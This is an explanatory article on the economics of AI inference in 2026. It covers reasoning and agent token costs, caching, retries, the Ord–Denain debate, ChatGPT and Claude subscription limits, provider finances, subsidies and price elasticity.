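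Reasoning can easily push a task past that point, and an agent can use dozens of times as many tokens as a single answer. But newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work. In late 2026, the cost per task on standard tests rose for some leading models and fell for others.

### How a reasoning model spends tokens

A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computing for each, so it has to write more to spend longer on a hard question. A reasoning model therefore writes out its working first. It tries an approach, checks it, perhaps abandons it for another, and then uses all of that text to write the answer. The customer pays for the working, including any abandoned attempts, as well as the answer.

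In the 2025 interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, the Oxford philosopher compared letting a model reason for longer to giving an employee more time for a job. A model that answers straight away is like someone who has to submit their first draft of a client's report. Ord's extreme example is a preview version of o3, which OpenAI tested on a set of brain-teasers. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, writing about 50 pages each time, and gave the answer that came up most often. This cost more than $1,000 per puzzle, while Ord thinks a person would solve one for less than $5.

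The number of reasoning tokens depends on the question as well as the effort setting. At higher effort, a model tends to explore more approaches and check more of its work, which adds many tokens on hard questions but may add very few on easy ones.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the effect on cost when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Its cost per task is a weighted average across the tests and includes input, cached text, reasoning and answers.

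| Model and effort setting, October 2026 | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |

Raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort added 23 points to its score and made each task ten times as expensive. Sol at maximum effort scored 20 points more than Opus at low effort and cost 29 cents more per task, so a customer who had turned Opus down to save money would have done better to switch to Sol. Sol's price per token was half that of Opus, but at maximum effort it cost an eighth as much per task, so it must have used far fewer tokens, perhaps a quarter as many.

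Effort also seems to matter more on harder work. The gap between Sol's lowest and highest scores was 10 points on the previous version of the index and 20 on the new one.

Customers can pay more to get the same tokens faster. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price.

### How an agent multiplies the bill

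A language model needs other software to open a file or search a website. The model writes a request, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. An agent repeats this loop until it finishes the job or stops without finishing.

As in a long chat, the whole history normally goes back to the model with each call, including the instructions, the earlier steps and every document the agent has opened. A file that the agent opens at the start of a long job can therefore appear on the bill dozens of times. If an agent starts with *S* tokens of text, makes *n* calls, and adds *g* tokens to the history with each call, then:

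*total input tokens = n × S + g × n(n – 1) / 2*

Because of the second term, input grows faster than the number of calls.

Suppose Nora wants to know which of her tenants are behind on rent. She could paste 10,000 tokens of records into a single question, or she could give an agent 10,000 tokens of instructions and background and let it look through her bank statements and tenancy files. The agent makes 20 calls. In each, it writes 500 tokens of reasoning and requests, and the software adds 1,500 tokens of results. Nora uses GPT-6 Astra at its September price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

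| Nora's rent question (invented) | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 10,000 | 500 | $0.13 |
| Answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 10,000 | 5,500 | $0.38 |
| Agent, 20 calls, no cache | 580,000 | 10,000 | $6.30 |
| Agent, 20 calls, with cache | 580,000 | 10,000 | $1.63 |

Reasoning triples the cost of a single answer. Without a cache, the agent costs about 50 times as much as the immediate answer. Input accounts for 92% of the agent's cost, and nearly all of that input is text the model has already processed. If the job took 40 calls instead of 20, the cost without a cache would more than triple, to $20.60. The agent also finds the records, which Nora would otherwise have to do herself.

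#### Cached input

A provider can cache the results of processing a piece of text and reuse them when the next call begins with the same text. This saves computing, and the provider passes on some of the saving. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charged 90% less than the standard input price for text read from the cache and 25% more for text stored there, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

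Only 48,000 of the input tokens Nora's agent sends are new. These cost 60 cents at the higher price for storing text in the cache. The other 532,000 are repeats, which cost 53 cents to read from the cache instead of $5.32 at the normal input price. With 50 cents for output, the total is $1.63, or 74% less than without a cache.

The effect is larger for agents that work longer. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that running the model through Artificial Analysis's whole index at maximum effort took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, or about 100 input tokens for every output token. At full price, the input would have cost about $226,000 and the output $11,000. Anthropic discounts cached input on this model by about 98%, so the input would cost around $5,000 if nearly all of it came from the cache. Price comparisons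 that assume three input tokens per output token, as Zhu's does, are a poor guide to the cost of work like this.

The saving depends on how the customer runs the agent. Franzen's price table for Anthropic lists separate prices for storing text for five minutes and for an hour. If an agent stops to ask for approval and Nora answers the next morning, the stored text will have expired and she pays to process the whole history again. A change near the beginning of the history has the same effect, because the cache works only for text that matches from the start.

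#### Retries

Agents sometimes fail, and a failed run costs about as much as a successful one. If one run in four fails and Nora starts it again each time, the average cost of a finished job rises from $1.63 to $2.18.

Retries matter more for long jobs. *Agent economics*, an online essay with a simple model of these costs, builds on an analysis by Ord in which an agent's chance of success halves with every additional stretch of work of a certain length, its "half-life". The average number of attempts per success then doubles with each half-life:

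*cost per success = cost per hour × hours × 2^(hours / half-life)*

If an agent has a half-life of two hours, it needs two attempts on average to complete a two-hour job, 16 for an eight-hour job and 256 for a 16-hour job. The cost of hiring a person rises only in proportion to the hours worked. The essay concludes that cheaper tokens can only slightly extend the length of job for which agents are worth using.

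That conclusion is a little too strong. If an hour's work costs $1 from an agent and $50 from a person, the agent is cheaper for jobs of up to about 11 hours. Cutting the agent's price 13-fold raises that limit to about 19 hours, while doubling its half-life raises it to about 23. The model also assumes that each retry starts from the beginning, but a programming agent that tests its work as it goes can often repeat just the step that failed.

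### Are tasks using more tokens?

The most recent tests show Anthropic's best model using many more tokens per task and OpenAI's using fewer.

Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at maximum effort, compared with $13.04 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in October. The cost doubled even though Anthropic had cut its list prices by 20%, so the new model probably used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task. Artificial Analysis made a minor revision to the index between the two measurements, which may account for some of the change. The new model scored 65, at least seven points above the old one, and took an average of 44 minutes per task.

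24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of reading cached input.

OpenAI did the opposite, as it had promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, the model used 22% fewer tokens than its predecessor, its price was 20% lower, and its cost per task fell by nearly half. The first two changes alone would reduce the cost by 38%. Much of the rest of the reduction probably came from the price of cached input, which OpenAI cut from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

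At the new prices, and with the same 25% premium for storing text, Nora's $1.63 agent job would cost $1.09. If it also used 22% fewer tokens, it would cost 85 cents, 48% less than the original cost.

How much a new model changes the cost of a task can depend on the kind of work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tokens cost 60% less. On the general index, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol but cost 75% more per task. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about the same.

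These comparisons all hold the tasks roughly constant, but customers also give newer models longer jobs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a cost of $1.67 per task in September, on an older version of the index. In October, the same model at the same effort cost $6.24 per task on version 5, which includes more long agent tasks, such as office projects with thousands of source files. The average cost nearly quadrupled because the tasks had changed, so comparing the two figures without checking the version would wrongly suggest that the model had become more expensive for the same work.

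#### Older usage data

Customer records show faster growth than tests do, but they mix longer tasks with other changes. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the average organisation among its business customers used about 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year before. That growth includes new users within each organisation, more tasks per user and more reasoning per task. It also starts from a very low base, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The figure is good evidence that businesses adopted reasoning models quickly, but it provides almost no information about the cost of a task.

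OpenRouter's study of more than 100 trillion tokens, also from December 2025, comes closer to measuring tokens per task because it gives averages per request. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average input grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400, roughly a fourfold increase in total. But a request is a single call to a model, and an agent may make dozens of calls to finish one task. If agents became more common over those two years, tokens per task grew more than fourfold.

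In April 2025, Epoch AI found that the average output on benchmark questions was getting about 2.2 times longer each year for ordinary models and five times longer for reasoning models. These figures count tokens per question, so new users and extra tasks don't affect them. But they compare newer models with older ones, and the newer models may also get more questions right.

None of these sources gives a long time series for the cost of completing the same task. Zhu tried to build one and initially reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but later withdrew that finding.

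### Is the cost of running models a lasting burden?

Ord has argued that AI companies increasingly improve their models through longer reasoning, which makes the models expensive to run. Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the expense does not last.

#### Ord's argument

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length has grown exponentially, from a few seconds to hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that hardly anyone asks what this work costs. Dividing the cost of an agent's two-hour task by two gives an hourly rate to compare with a person's wage. That rate would stay the same if costs grew only as fast as task length, but Ord found moderate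 evidence that it was rising exponentially for the newest models.

A company can improve a reasoning model by training it with more reinforcement learning or by letting it write more when it answers. OpenAI published a chart of both effects with its first reasoning model, o1. On a school mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing during the answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much in training raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Since the gain from training was about half as large, Ord inferred that training would need two such increases, or 10,000 times as much computing, to match the gain from extra computing during the answer.

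A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for a long answer every time someone asks a question. Ord concluded in the 2025 interview that people could no longer use the best AI system for less than the price of a can of Coke a day.

#### Denain's reply

Denain agrees with much of this, including Ord's point that new capabilities can be expensive to use at first. When a model can already solve a problem by reasoning for longer, letting it do so often uses computing power more efficiently than training it further. Reinforcement learning does let models do new things, but largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Harder tasks also often need more steps anyway.

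Ord and Denain disagree about how costs will change. Ord's analysis of agents covers only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how much less the same work costs a year later. Denain expects the cost of a given capability to fall about 5- to 10-fold a year, because smaller models catch up with larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and hardware and software improve.

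Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well at low effort with about 5 million. The list price per million output tokens was about three times as high for GPT-5.2 ($14, compared with $4.40), but the total cost still fell by nearly two-thirds, from about $189 to $70.

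If a capability costs $50,000 per use when it first appears, a 10-fold yearly decline brings it down to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. With a 5-fold yearly decline, it still costs $2,000 after two years.

Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and training methods have probably improved since. In one smaller-scale comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computing.

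Denain admits that the decline in costs could slow. Very small models may never be able to do some kinds of work. Models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work.

#### Which of them is right?

Denain has the stronger case on whether a particular capability stays expensive. Epoch AI later estimated that costs fall 13-fold a year, which is even faster than the range Denain used, though this estimate also relies on benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost within about ten weeks, which also supports Denain's case.

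Ord's concern still applies to buyers who always want the newest capability. By the time last year's best result has become cheap, they have moved on to a model like Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 a task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, reports that newer models can also make use of larger token budgets than older ones. A customer with a hard enough problem can therefore make use of more tokens each year.

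This pattern may not last either. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord acknowledged that nobody knows whether researchers will find good new ways to scale up AI.

### Why longer reasoning does not refute the 13-fold figure

Epoch AI's 13-fold decline already accounts for the growth in reasoning, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost per question, which includes the reasoning tokens.

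In the two tasks at the start of this section, the older model costs 2 cents and the newer one 3 cents. If both reach the same score, the older model is still the cheapest way to get it, so the measured cost doesn't change. If the newer model can reach that score at low effort with 3,000 tokens, it costs 0.9 cents, and the measured cost falls by 55%. A customer who leaves the newer model at high effort still pays 3 cents but gets a better answer, which belongs to a different point on Epoch AI's curves.

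Extra tokens therefore raise bills mainly when buyers use them for better answers or harder tasks. But some of the spending is waste. A firm that runs every request at maximum effort pays for reasoning that easy questions don't need, so its bill can rise with no benefit even as the cheapest way to do the same work falls in price.

### Costs outside the model

A benchmark has an answer key, but someone who gives an agent real work has to check whether the result is right. Mira, who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, called the figure they measured the "price of cognition". Mira expects the "price of trust", which also includes retries, the software around the model, automatic checks, and a person to approve the result, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This prediction isn't based on measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it.

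Suppose an agent's run costs $6.24, the October average for GPT-6 Astra, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result. The check costs $15, so the total is $21.24. If the cost of the run then falls 13-fold, to 48 cents, the total falls only 27%, to $15.48.

Rejected work makes the employee's time even more important. If the employee rejects half the results and the agent starts again each time, each accepted result costs $42.48 on average. Making the tokens free would save $12.48, while a model that cost the same per attempt but got 80% of its results accepted would save $15.93.

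## Do subscribers to OpenAI and Anthropic plans see the falling cost?

Subscribers see the falling cost mostly in better models and more free or cheap access, and hardly at all in the fee. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI launched it in February 2023, and Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) still listed it at $20 in September 2026. How much work the $20 buys depends on usage limits, which OpenAI changed several times in the second half of 2026, not always in subscribers' favour.

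### What the plans cost

Claude Pro cost $20 a month in May 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, still cost $20 in spring 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also added more expensive plans. Anthropic introduced Max, which started at $100, in April 2025. OpenAI introduced a $200 Pro plan in December 2024, a $100 one in spring 2026 and a $500 one in September 2026. The $500 plan came with OpenAI's fastest speed setting, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*.

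OpenAI also added a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which it began selling in the United States in early 2026 for $8 a month. Go allows ten times as many messages, uploads and images as the free plan, and OpenAI set local prices for it in some other countries. According to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026), American users of the free plan and Go saw advertisements by April, so advertisers now pay part of the cost.

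These were the main plans for individuals in autumn 2026:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Models | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Limited |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | More than Free |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Sol for chat; GPT-6 Astra in some tools | More than Go |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | As Plus, with extra "Pro" models | More at each fee |
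| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Limited |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Also Opus; Fable at an extra charge | Standard weekly limit |
| Claude Max | $100 | Also Fable, up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Claude Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Claude Pro |

Consumers see the falling cost most clearly in the free plans. In spring 2025, OpenAI offered o3 only to paying customers. Anyone can now use GPT-5.6 Luna for free, and Roodman and Bye estimated that Luna matches o3's score on a PhD-level science exam at 1/725 of the cost. But free use was limited to ten messages every five hours in April, according to Fritz AI. FreeAcademy's *Claude Pro vs Max vs Free (2026)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's free plan also expanded in February, gaining features such as Projects, which keep related chats and documents together.

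Subscribers who want the best model have done less well. In May 2025, the $20 Claude Pro plan included Opus 4, then Anthropic's top model. Pro subscribers can now use Anthropic's top model, Fable, only by buying usage credits on top of their subscription. The Max plan includes Fable but costs five times as much.

Max and Ultra give no discount on weekly use, since the allowance rises in proportion to the fee, fivefold on Max and tenfold on Ultra. Anthropic also lists monthly API credits of $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, as much as the plans cost. The credits are a good deal, but only for subscribers who also build software on Claude.

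### Why the fee stays at $20

When an answer becomes cheaper to produce, a provider can lower the subscription fee, allow more answers, offer better ones or keep the savings. Lowering the fee would reduce revenue from every current subscriber, including those content to pay $20. A better model attracts new subscribers and gives current ones a reason to stay.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed how many messages a Plus subscriber could send to the company's coding tool in each five-hour period: 15 to 80 with GPT-5.5, the newest model, 20 to 100 with the slightly older GPT-5.4, and 60 to 350 with the small GPT-5.4-mini. Someone who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 therefore got better answers but 20–25% fewer messages for the same fee, while someone who chose GPT-5.4-mini got at least four times as many messages as with GPT-5.5. Subscribers, like API customers, get the most from falling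 costs if they don't insist on the best model.

Competition also affects the fee. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell plans at $20, $100 and $200, but their costs are unlikely to be that similar. The fees probably reflect what people will pay and what the other company charges. As long as neither company wants to start a price war over subscriptions, they compete through models and limits instead. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports one such change, which took effect permanently on 14 September. For a subscriber who always used the full allowance, it lowered the price per unit of usage by 20%.

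#### Light and heavy users

A single fee also has to cover people who use very different amounts. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $20 a month. Eight use $4 of computing each, one uses $20 and one uses $100. The provider collects $200 and spends $152, so the plan makes money even though its heaviest user costs five times the fee. The eight light users pay $160 for $32 of computing, and the $128 difference covers the $80 loss on the heaviest user.

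If the price of computing halves and nobody changes their habits, the provider's cost falls to $76 and it could afford to charge everyone $10. But the heaviest user might start running agents overnight and use ten times as many tokens. That person would then cost the provider $500 a month, more than all ten subscribers pay together. A usage limit protects the provider from this without affecting the light users, who never reach it.

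#### A $20 plan over a year

A limit can also change what everyone else gets for the fee. Omar, an invented history teacher, uses a $20 plan to make worksheets. His provider measures his monthly allowance by what the same work would cost at API prices.

| Omar's plan (invented) | January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| One worksheet at API prices | 20 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
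| Monthly allowance at API prices | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Worksheets within the allowance | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Fee per worksheet if he uses the full allowance | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Fee per worksheet if he makes 100 | 20 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |

In July a more efficient model lets Omar make twice as many worksheets for the same fee. In December the provider halves his allowance, which doubles the price per worksheet but leaves his fee unchanged. He can again make 200 worksheets a month, as in January, but the provider now spends half as much on him. To keep making 400, he would have to buy the other 200 at API prices, which would double his bill to $40. If he makes only 100 a month, he notices neither change.

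### OpenAI's limits in autumn 2026

OpenAI announced a cut much like Omar's to the allowance on its $200 Pro plan. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, reports that OpenAI stopped selling the plan to new customers on 10 September because of high demand for GPT-6 Astra. When sales resumed at the end of the month, the plan still cost $200 but came with about half its previous allowance, measured at API prices.

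OpenAI said the lower allowance reflected its increasingly efficient models. If a task cost half as much at API prices, half the allowance would cover the same number of tasks. Subscribers would be no better or worse off than before, and OpenAI would keep the whole saving.

OpenAI planned to move existing $200 subscribers to the lower allowance at the end of October, but backed down after they objected. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reports that OpenAI doubled the limits on all three Pro plans on 29 October. This cancelled the cut to the $200 plan, whose subscribers could expect to get more done as the models improved. Anyone who used the whole allowance on the $100 plan now paid half as much for the same work.

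In May, OpenAI's $200 plan normally included 20 times as much Codex use as Plus for ten times the fee. If that multiple still applied in September, the cut would have halved it to ten times the use for ten times the fee. That would have removed the discount for heavy users and matched the terms of Anthropic's Claude Ultra. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact allowances, so subscribers can't check this.

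#### A metering mistake

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and told subscribers that they would get more done within their limits because the new models needed fewer output tokens. About a week later it admitted that it had been undercounting their usage. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reports that the correction meant paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure as 40% for Astra and 25% for Sol, and reports that OpenAI reset every paid account's limits once to compensate.

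If "40% faster" means that each task uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a full allowance now covers 29% fewer Astra tasks than it did the week before, which raises the price per task by 40% for subscribers who reach their limits. API customers, who pay by the token, had just received a 20% price cut on the same model.

Subscribers may still be better off than they were in October. The cost per task on standard tests fell by nearly half between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI now counts use at API prices, the same allowance should cover nearly twice as many tasks. But a subscriber who started using Astra in the week of the mistake would have seen only the price rise.

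OpenAI also merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and Codex into one. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes the complaints on 1 December, including one on Reddit from a Plus subscriber who had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that rate, the allowance would have lasted 28 minutes. OpenAI expects people who only chat to notice little difference, and one Reddit post doesn't show how quickly the average subscriber uses the allowance. But subscribers are right to complain that they can't predict how much of their allowance a task will use.

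#### Limits on when people can work

Some limits restrict the timing of work more than the amount. On 25 August OpenAI brought back a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers who use Codex or ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer tasks. In comments quoted by tbreak, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads both ChatGPT and Codex, said the limit spreads demand over the day, which lets OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. He said it also stops casual users from accidentally using a whole week's allowance at once.

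The first reason makes economic sense, because a provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones. But the limit makes the plan less useful to someone who does all their work on a Saturday. In *Pro plan*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one Codex user reported that two messages sent just after a reset used 74% of the five-hour allowance and 22% of the weekly one. A full five-hour allowance was therefore about 30% of the weekly one, so this user could have used up the week's allowance in a little over three sessions.

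Subscribers can pay to avoid the five-hour limit. In October Anthropic dropped it for verified Ultra accounts and left the fee and the weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). OpenAI has promised not to bring the limit back on its $200 plan.

Faster modes also use up the allowance more quickly. OpenAI's Fast mode uses it at 2.5 times the normal rate, and Ultrafast, which comes only with the $500 plan, at eight times. A subscriber who always chose Ultrafast would get results sooner but only an eighth as much work from the same allowance.

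### From flat fees to metered coding

Flat fees came under pressure first in coding tools, because a programmer with an agent can use far more tokens than someone typing questions into a chat window. In June 2025 Cursor, a popular AI code editor, replaced the 500 fast requests a month in its $20 plan with $20 worth of use at API prices. Some subscribers ran up unexpected charges and complained, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

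Anthropic kept its flat fees but added weekly limits in August 2025, mainly to restrain people who ran Claude Code around the clock. It said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model in a month. Even if computing costs fell 13-fold over the next year, the same usage would still far exceed what the fee covered.

In 2026 OpenAI combined subscriptions with charges for use. Every ChatGPT plan, even the free one, includes some use of Codex, and Plus and Pro subscribers can buy credits for more. On 2 April OpenAI began to deduct these credits according to the tokens used instead of an average amount per message. This is fairer to people with small tasks, but it makes the cost of a large task harder to predict. Business customers can also choose Codex accounts that charge only for use.

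*Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* gives rates for OpenAI's Word, Excel and PowerPoint tools. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost 1,250 credits, and since the API price was $50, a credit is worth 4 cents. OpenAI estimates that a typical message costs 5 to 20 credits (20 to 80 cents) in Excel and 10 to 50 credits (40 cents to $2) in PowerPoint. Someone who has used up a Plus allowance could spend another $20 on ten large PowerPoint requests.

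Subscribers can also have OpenAI buy more credits automatically whenever their balance falls below a minimum they choose. In OpenAI's example, a balance of 40 credits triggers the purchase of 460 more, worth about $18. Subscribers can set a monthly maximum, but those who don't set one lose the main advantage of a flat fee, which is knowing the bill in advance.

OpenAI may go further. Its product head, Nick Turley, has suggested ending unlimited plans and compared them to unlimited electricity, according to Fritz AI. The comparison is reasonable for agents but weaker for ordinary chat, because people can read only so many answers a day and a light user may prefer to pay a little extra for a predictable bill.

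### What it costs to provide the service

Subscribers' fees have to cover computing, and the computing itself has not become cheaper. Phillips reports that the price of renting graphics chips rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Both can happen if each chip produces more tokens:

*computing cost per token = rental price per hour / tokens produced per hour*

For example, if a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $4 but a smaller model and better software let the chip produce 12 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 33 cents. The provider can then cut its prices by two-thirds while paying a third more for chips. But if output per hour stops growing, higher rents will raise the cost of a token by the same proportion.

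Higher chip prices have already reduced Anthropic's profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. It also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence of whether its prices cover the cost of serving customers.

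The cost of computing is a better guide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. Sacra, which researches technology companies, puts the figure at $9.863 billion and attributes the lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Revenue was 2.08 times computing costs in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue rose 47% between the two quarters, so these ratios imply that computing costs rose about 77%.

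Price cuts had a smaller effect. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have been.

Phillips concludes that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the shortfall is growing. Anthropic's figures support the claim of a worsening trend better than the claim that a shortfall exists. Its computing costs rose as a share of revenue, but revenue was still much larger than those costs.

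### Do investors' losses explain the falling prices?

AI companies could also lower their prices by selling at a loss and letting investors pay the difference. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. He suspected that the cost of AI would appear to fall much more slowly if the companies' losses were included.

A subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it grows as a share of cost. If providers had always charged half of what AI cost them, prices would have fallen at the same rate as costs. For subsidies to explain all of a 13-fold yearly fall in prices, a provider that covered its costs one year would have to charge less than 8% of them the next year and 0.6% the year after.

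Applying Lehr's proposed correction to Anthropic hardly affects the 13-fold decline. If Anthropic had charged enough in the third quarter to avoid an operating loss, its average price would have been about 3% higher.

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Leaked accounts for 2025, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI companies covered all their costs at the end of 2023 and were losing money at OpenAI's rate two years later. Prices falling 13-fold a year would have fallen 169-fold over those two years. Dividing by 2.6 to remove the effect of the losses leaves a 65-fold fall in costs, or about 8-fold a year.

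The real correction should be smaller, because OpenAI was already losing money in 2023 and because the $34 billion includes research and the training of future models. But companies may subsidise some models more than others, and Epoch AI's method selects the cheapest. OpenAI could have priced GPT-5.6 Luna below cost to win customers from rivals. Even if it charged only half of what Luna costs to run, the cost of the science exam would still have fallen about 360-fold, instead of 725-fold.

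Prices for open-weight models provide a separate check, because competition between sellers should keep them near the cost of running the models. Among the cost-effective open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of a given score on that exam still fell 4.6-fold a year. Investors may subsidise some of these sellers too, but subsidies probably don't account for most of a decline that large, year after year. Subsidies probably do make the 13-fold figure somewhat too high, as Lehr argues, but Lehr's claim that the curve would be much flatter without them is probably wrong.

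Subsidies matter more for the level of subscribers' fees. If OpenAI had raised every price by the same percentage to cover all its 2025 costs, and no customers had left, ChatGPT Plus would have cost about $52 a month. A subscriber who pays $20 may be getting a good deal partly at investors' expense, and might lose it if investors became less willing to fund losses.

#### Margins without training costs

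A company can make a profit on each answer and still lose money overall because of what it spends on training. The usual measure of that profit is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.

Sacra warns that Anthropic's figure for computing costs covers more than serving customers, so it does not establish a gross margin. But it does set a minimum for the share of revenue left after paying for the computing used to serve customers. If all the computing had gone to serving customers, that share would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The actual share must have been higher, because Anthropic certainly used some computing for training.

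PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% before Anthropic published its accounts. Given the later figures, that estimate looks too low unless costs other than computing, such as customer support and payment fees, took at least another 8% of revenue. According to the leaked accounts, close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, but those payments covered more than serving customers.

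These are averages across everything a company sells. Anthropic could be making a large profit on API sales and losing money on subscriptions, or the other way round. Neither company publishes how many tokens subscribers on each plan use, what those tokens cost to produce or how much of the computing goes to people who pay nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical $20 plan makes or loses money.

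## Does a lower price lead people to spend more?

When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, but they spend more only if their use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. The best available estimates suggest that, in the short run, use grows by about the same factor or less. Lower prices alone are therefore unlikely to explain why businesses' AI bills have grown so much.

### When a price cut raises spending

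The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is the same at every price, then:

*quantity = A × price^(–ε)*

Here ε is the elasticity, and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and what the models can do. Multiplying by the price gives spending:

*spending = A × price^(1–ε)*

A lower price raises spending if ε is above 1, because the exponent is then negative. It reduces spending if ε is below 1 and leaves it unchanged if ε is exactly 1.

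When the effective price for Ramp's customers fell from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, token use had to grow 1.69-fold to keep spending level. This is what the formula gives for four elasticities if nothing else changes:

| Elasticity | Token use is multiplied by | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | –41% |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | –15% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0% |
| 1.3 | 1.98 | +17% |

Token use rises in every row except the first, but spending rises only in the last. Small differences in elasticity affect spending more when the price falls further. If the price fell 13-fold, spending would rise by 29% at an elasticity of 1.1 and fall by 23% at 0.9.

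### What Jevons claimed about coal

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased total coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that efficiency made coal more attractive and opened up new uses for it.

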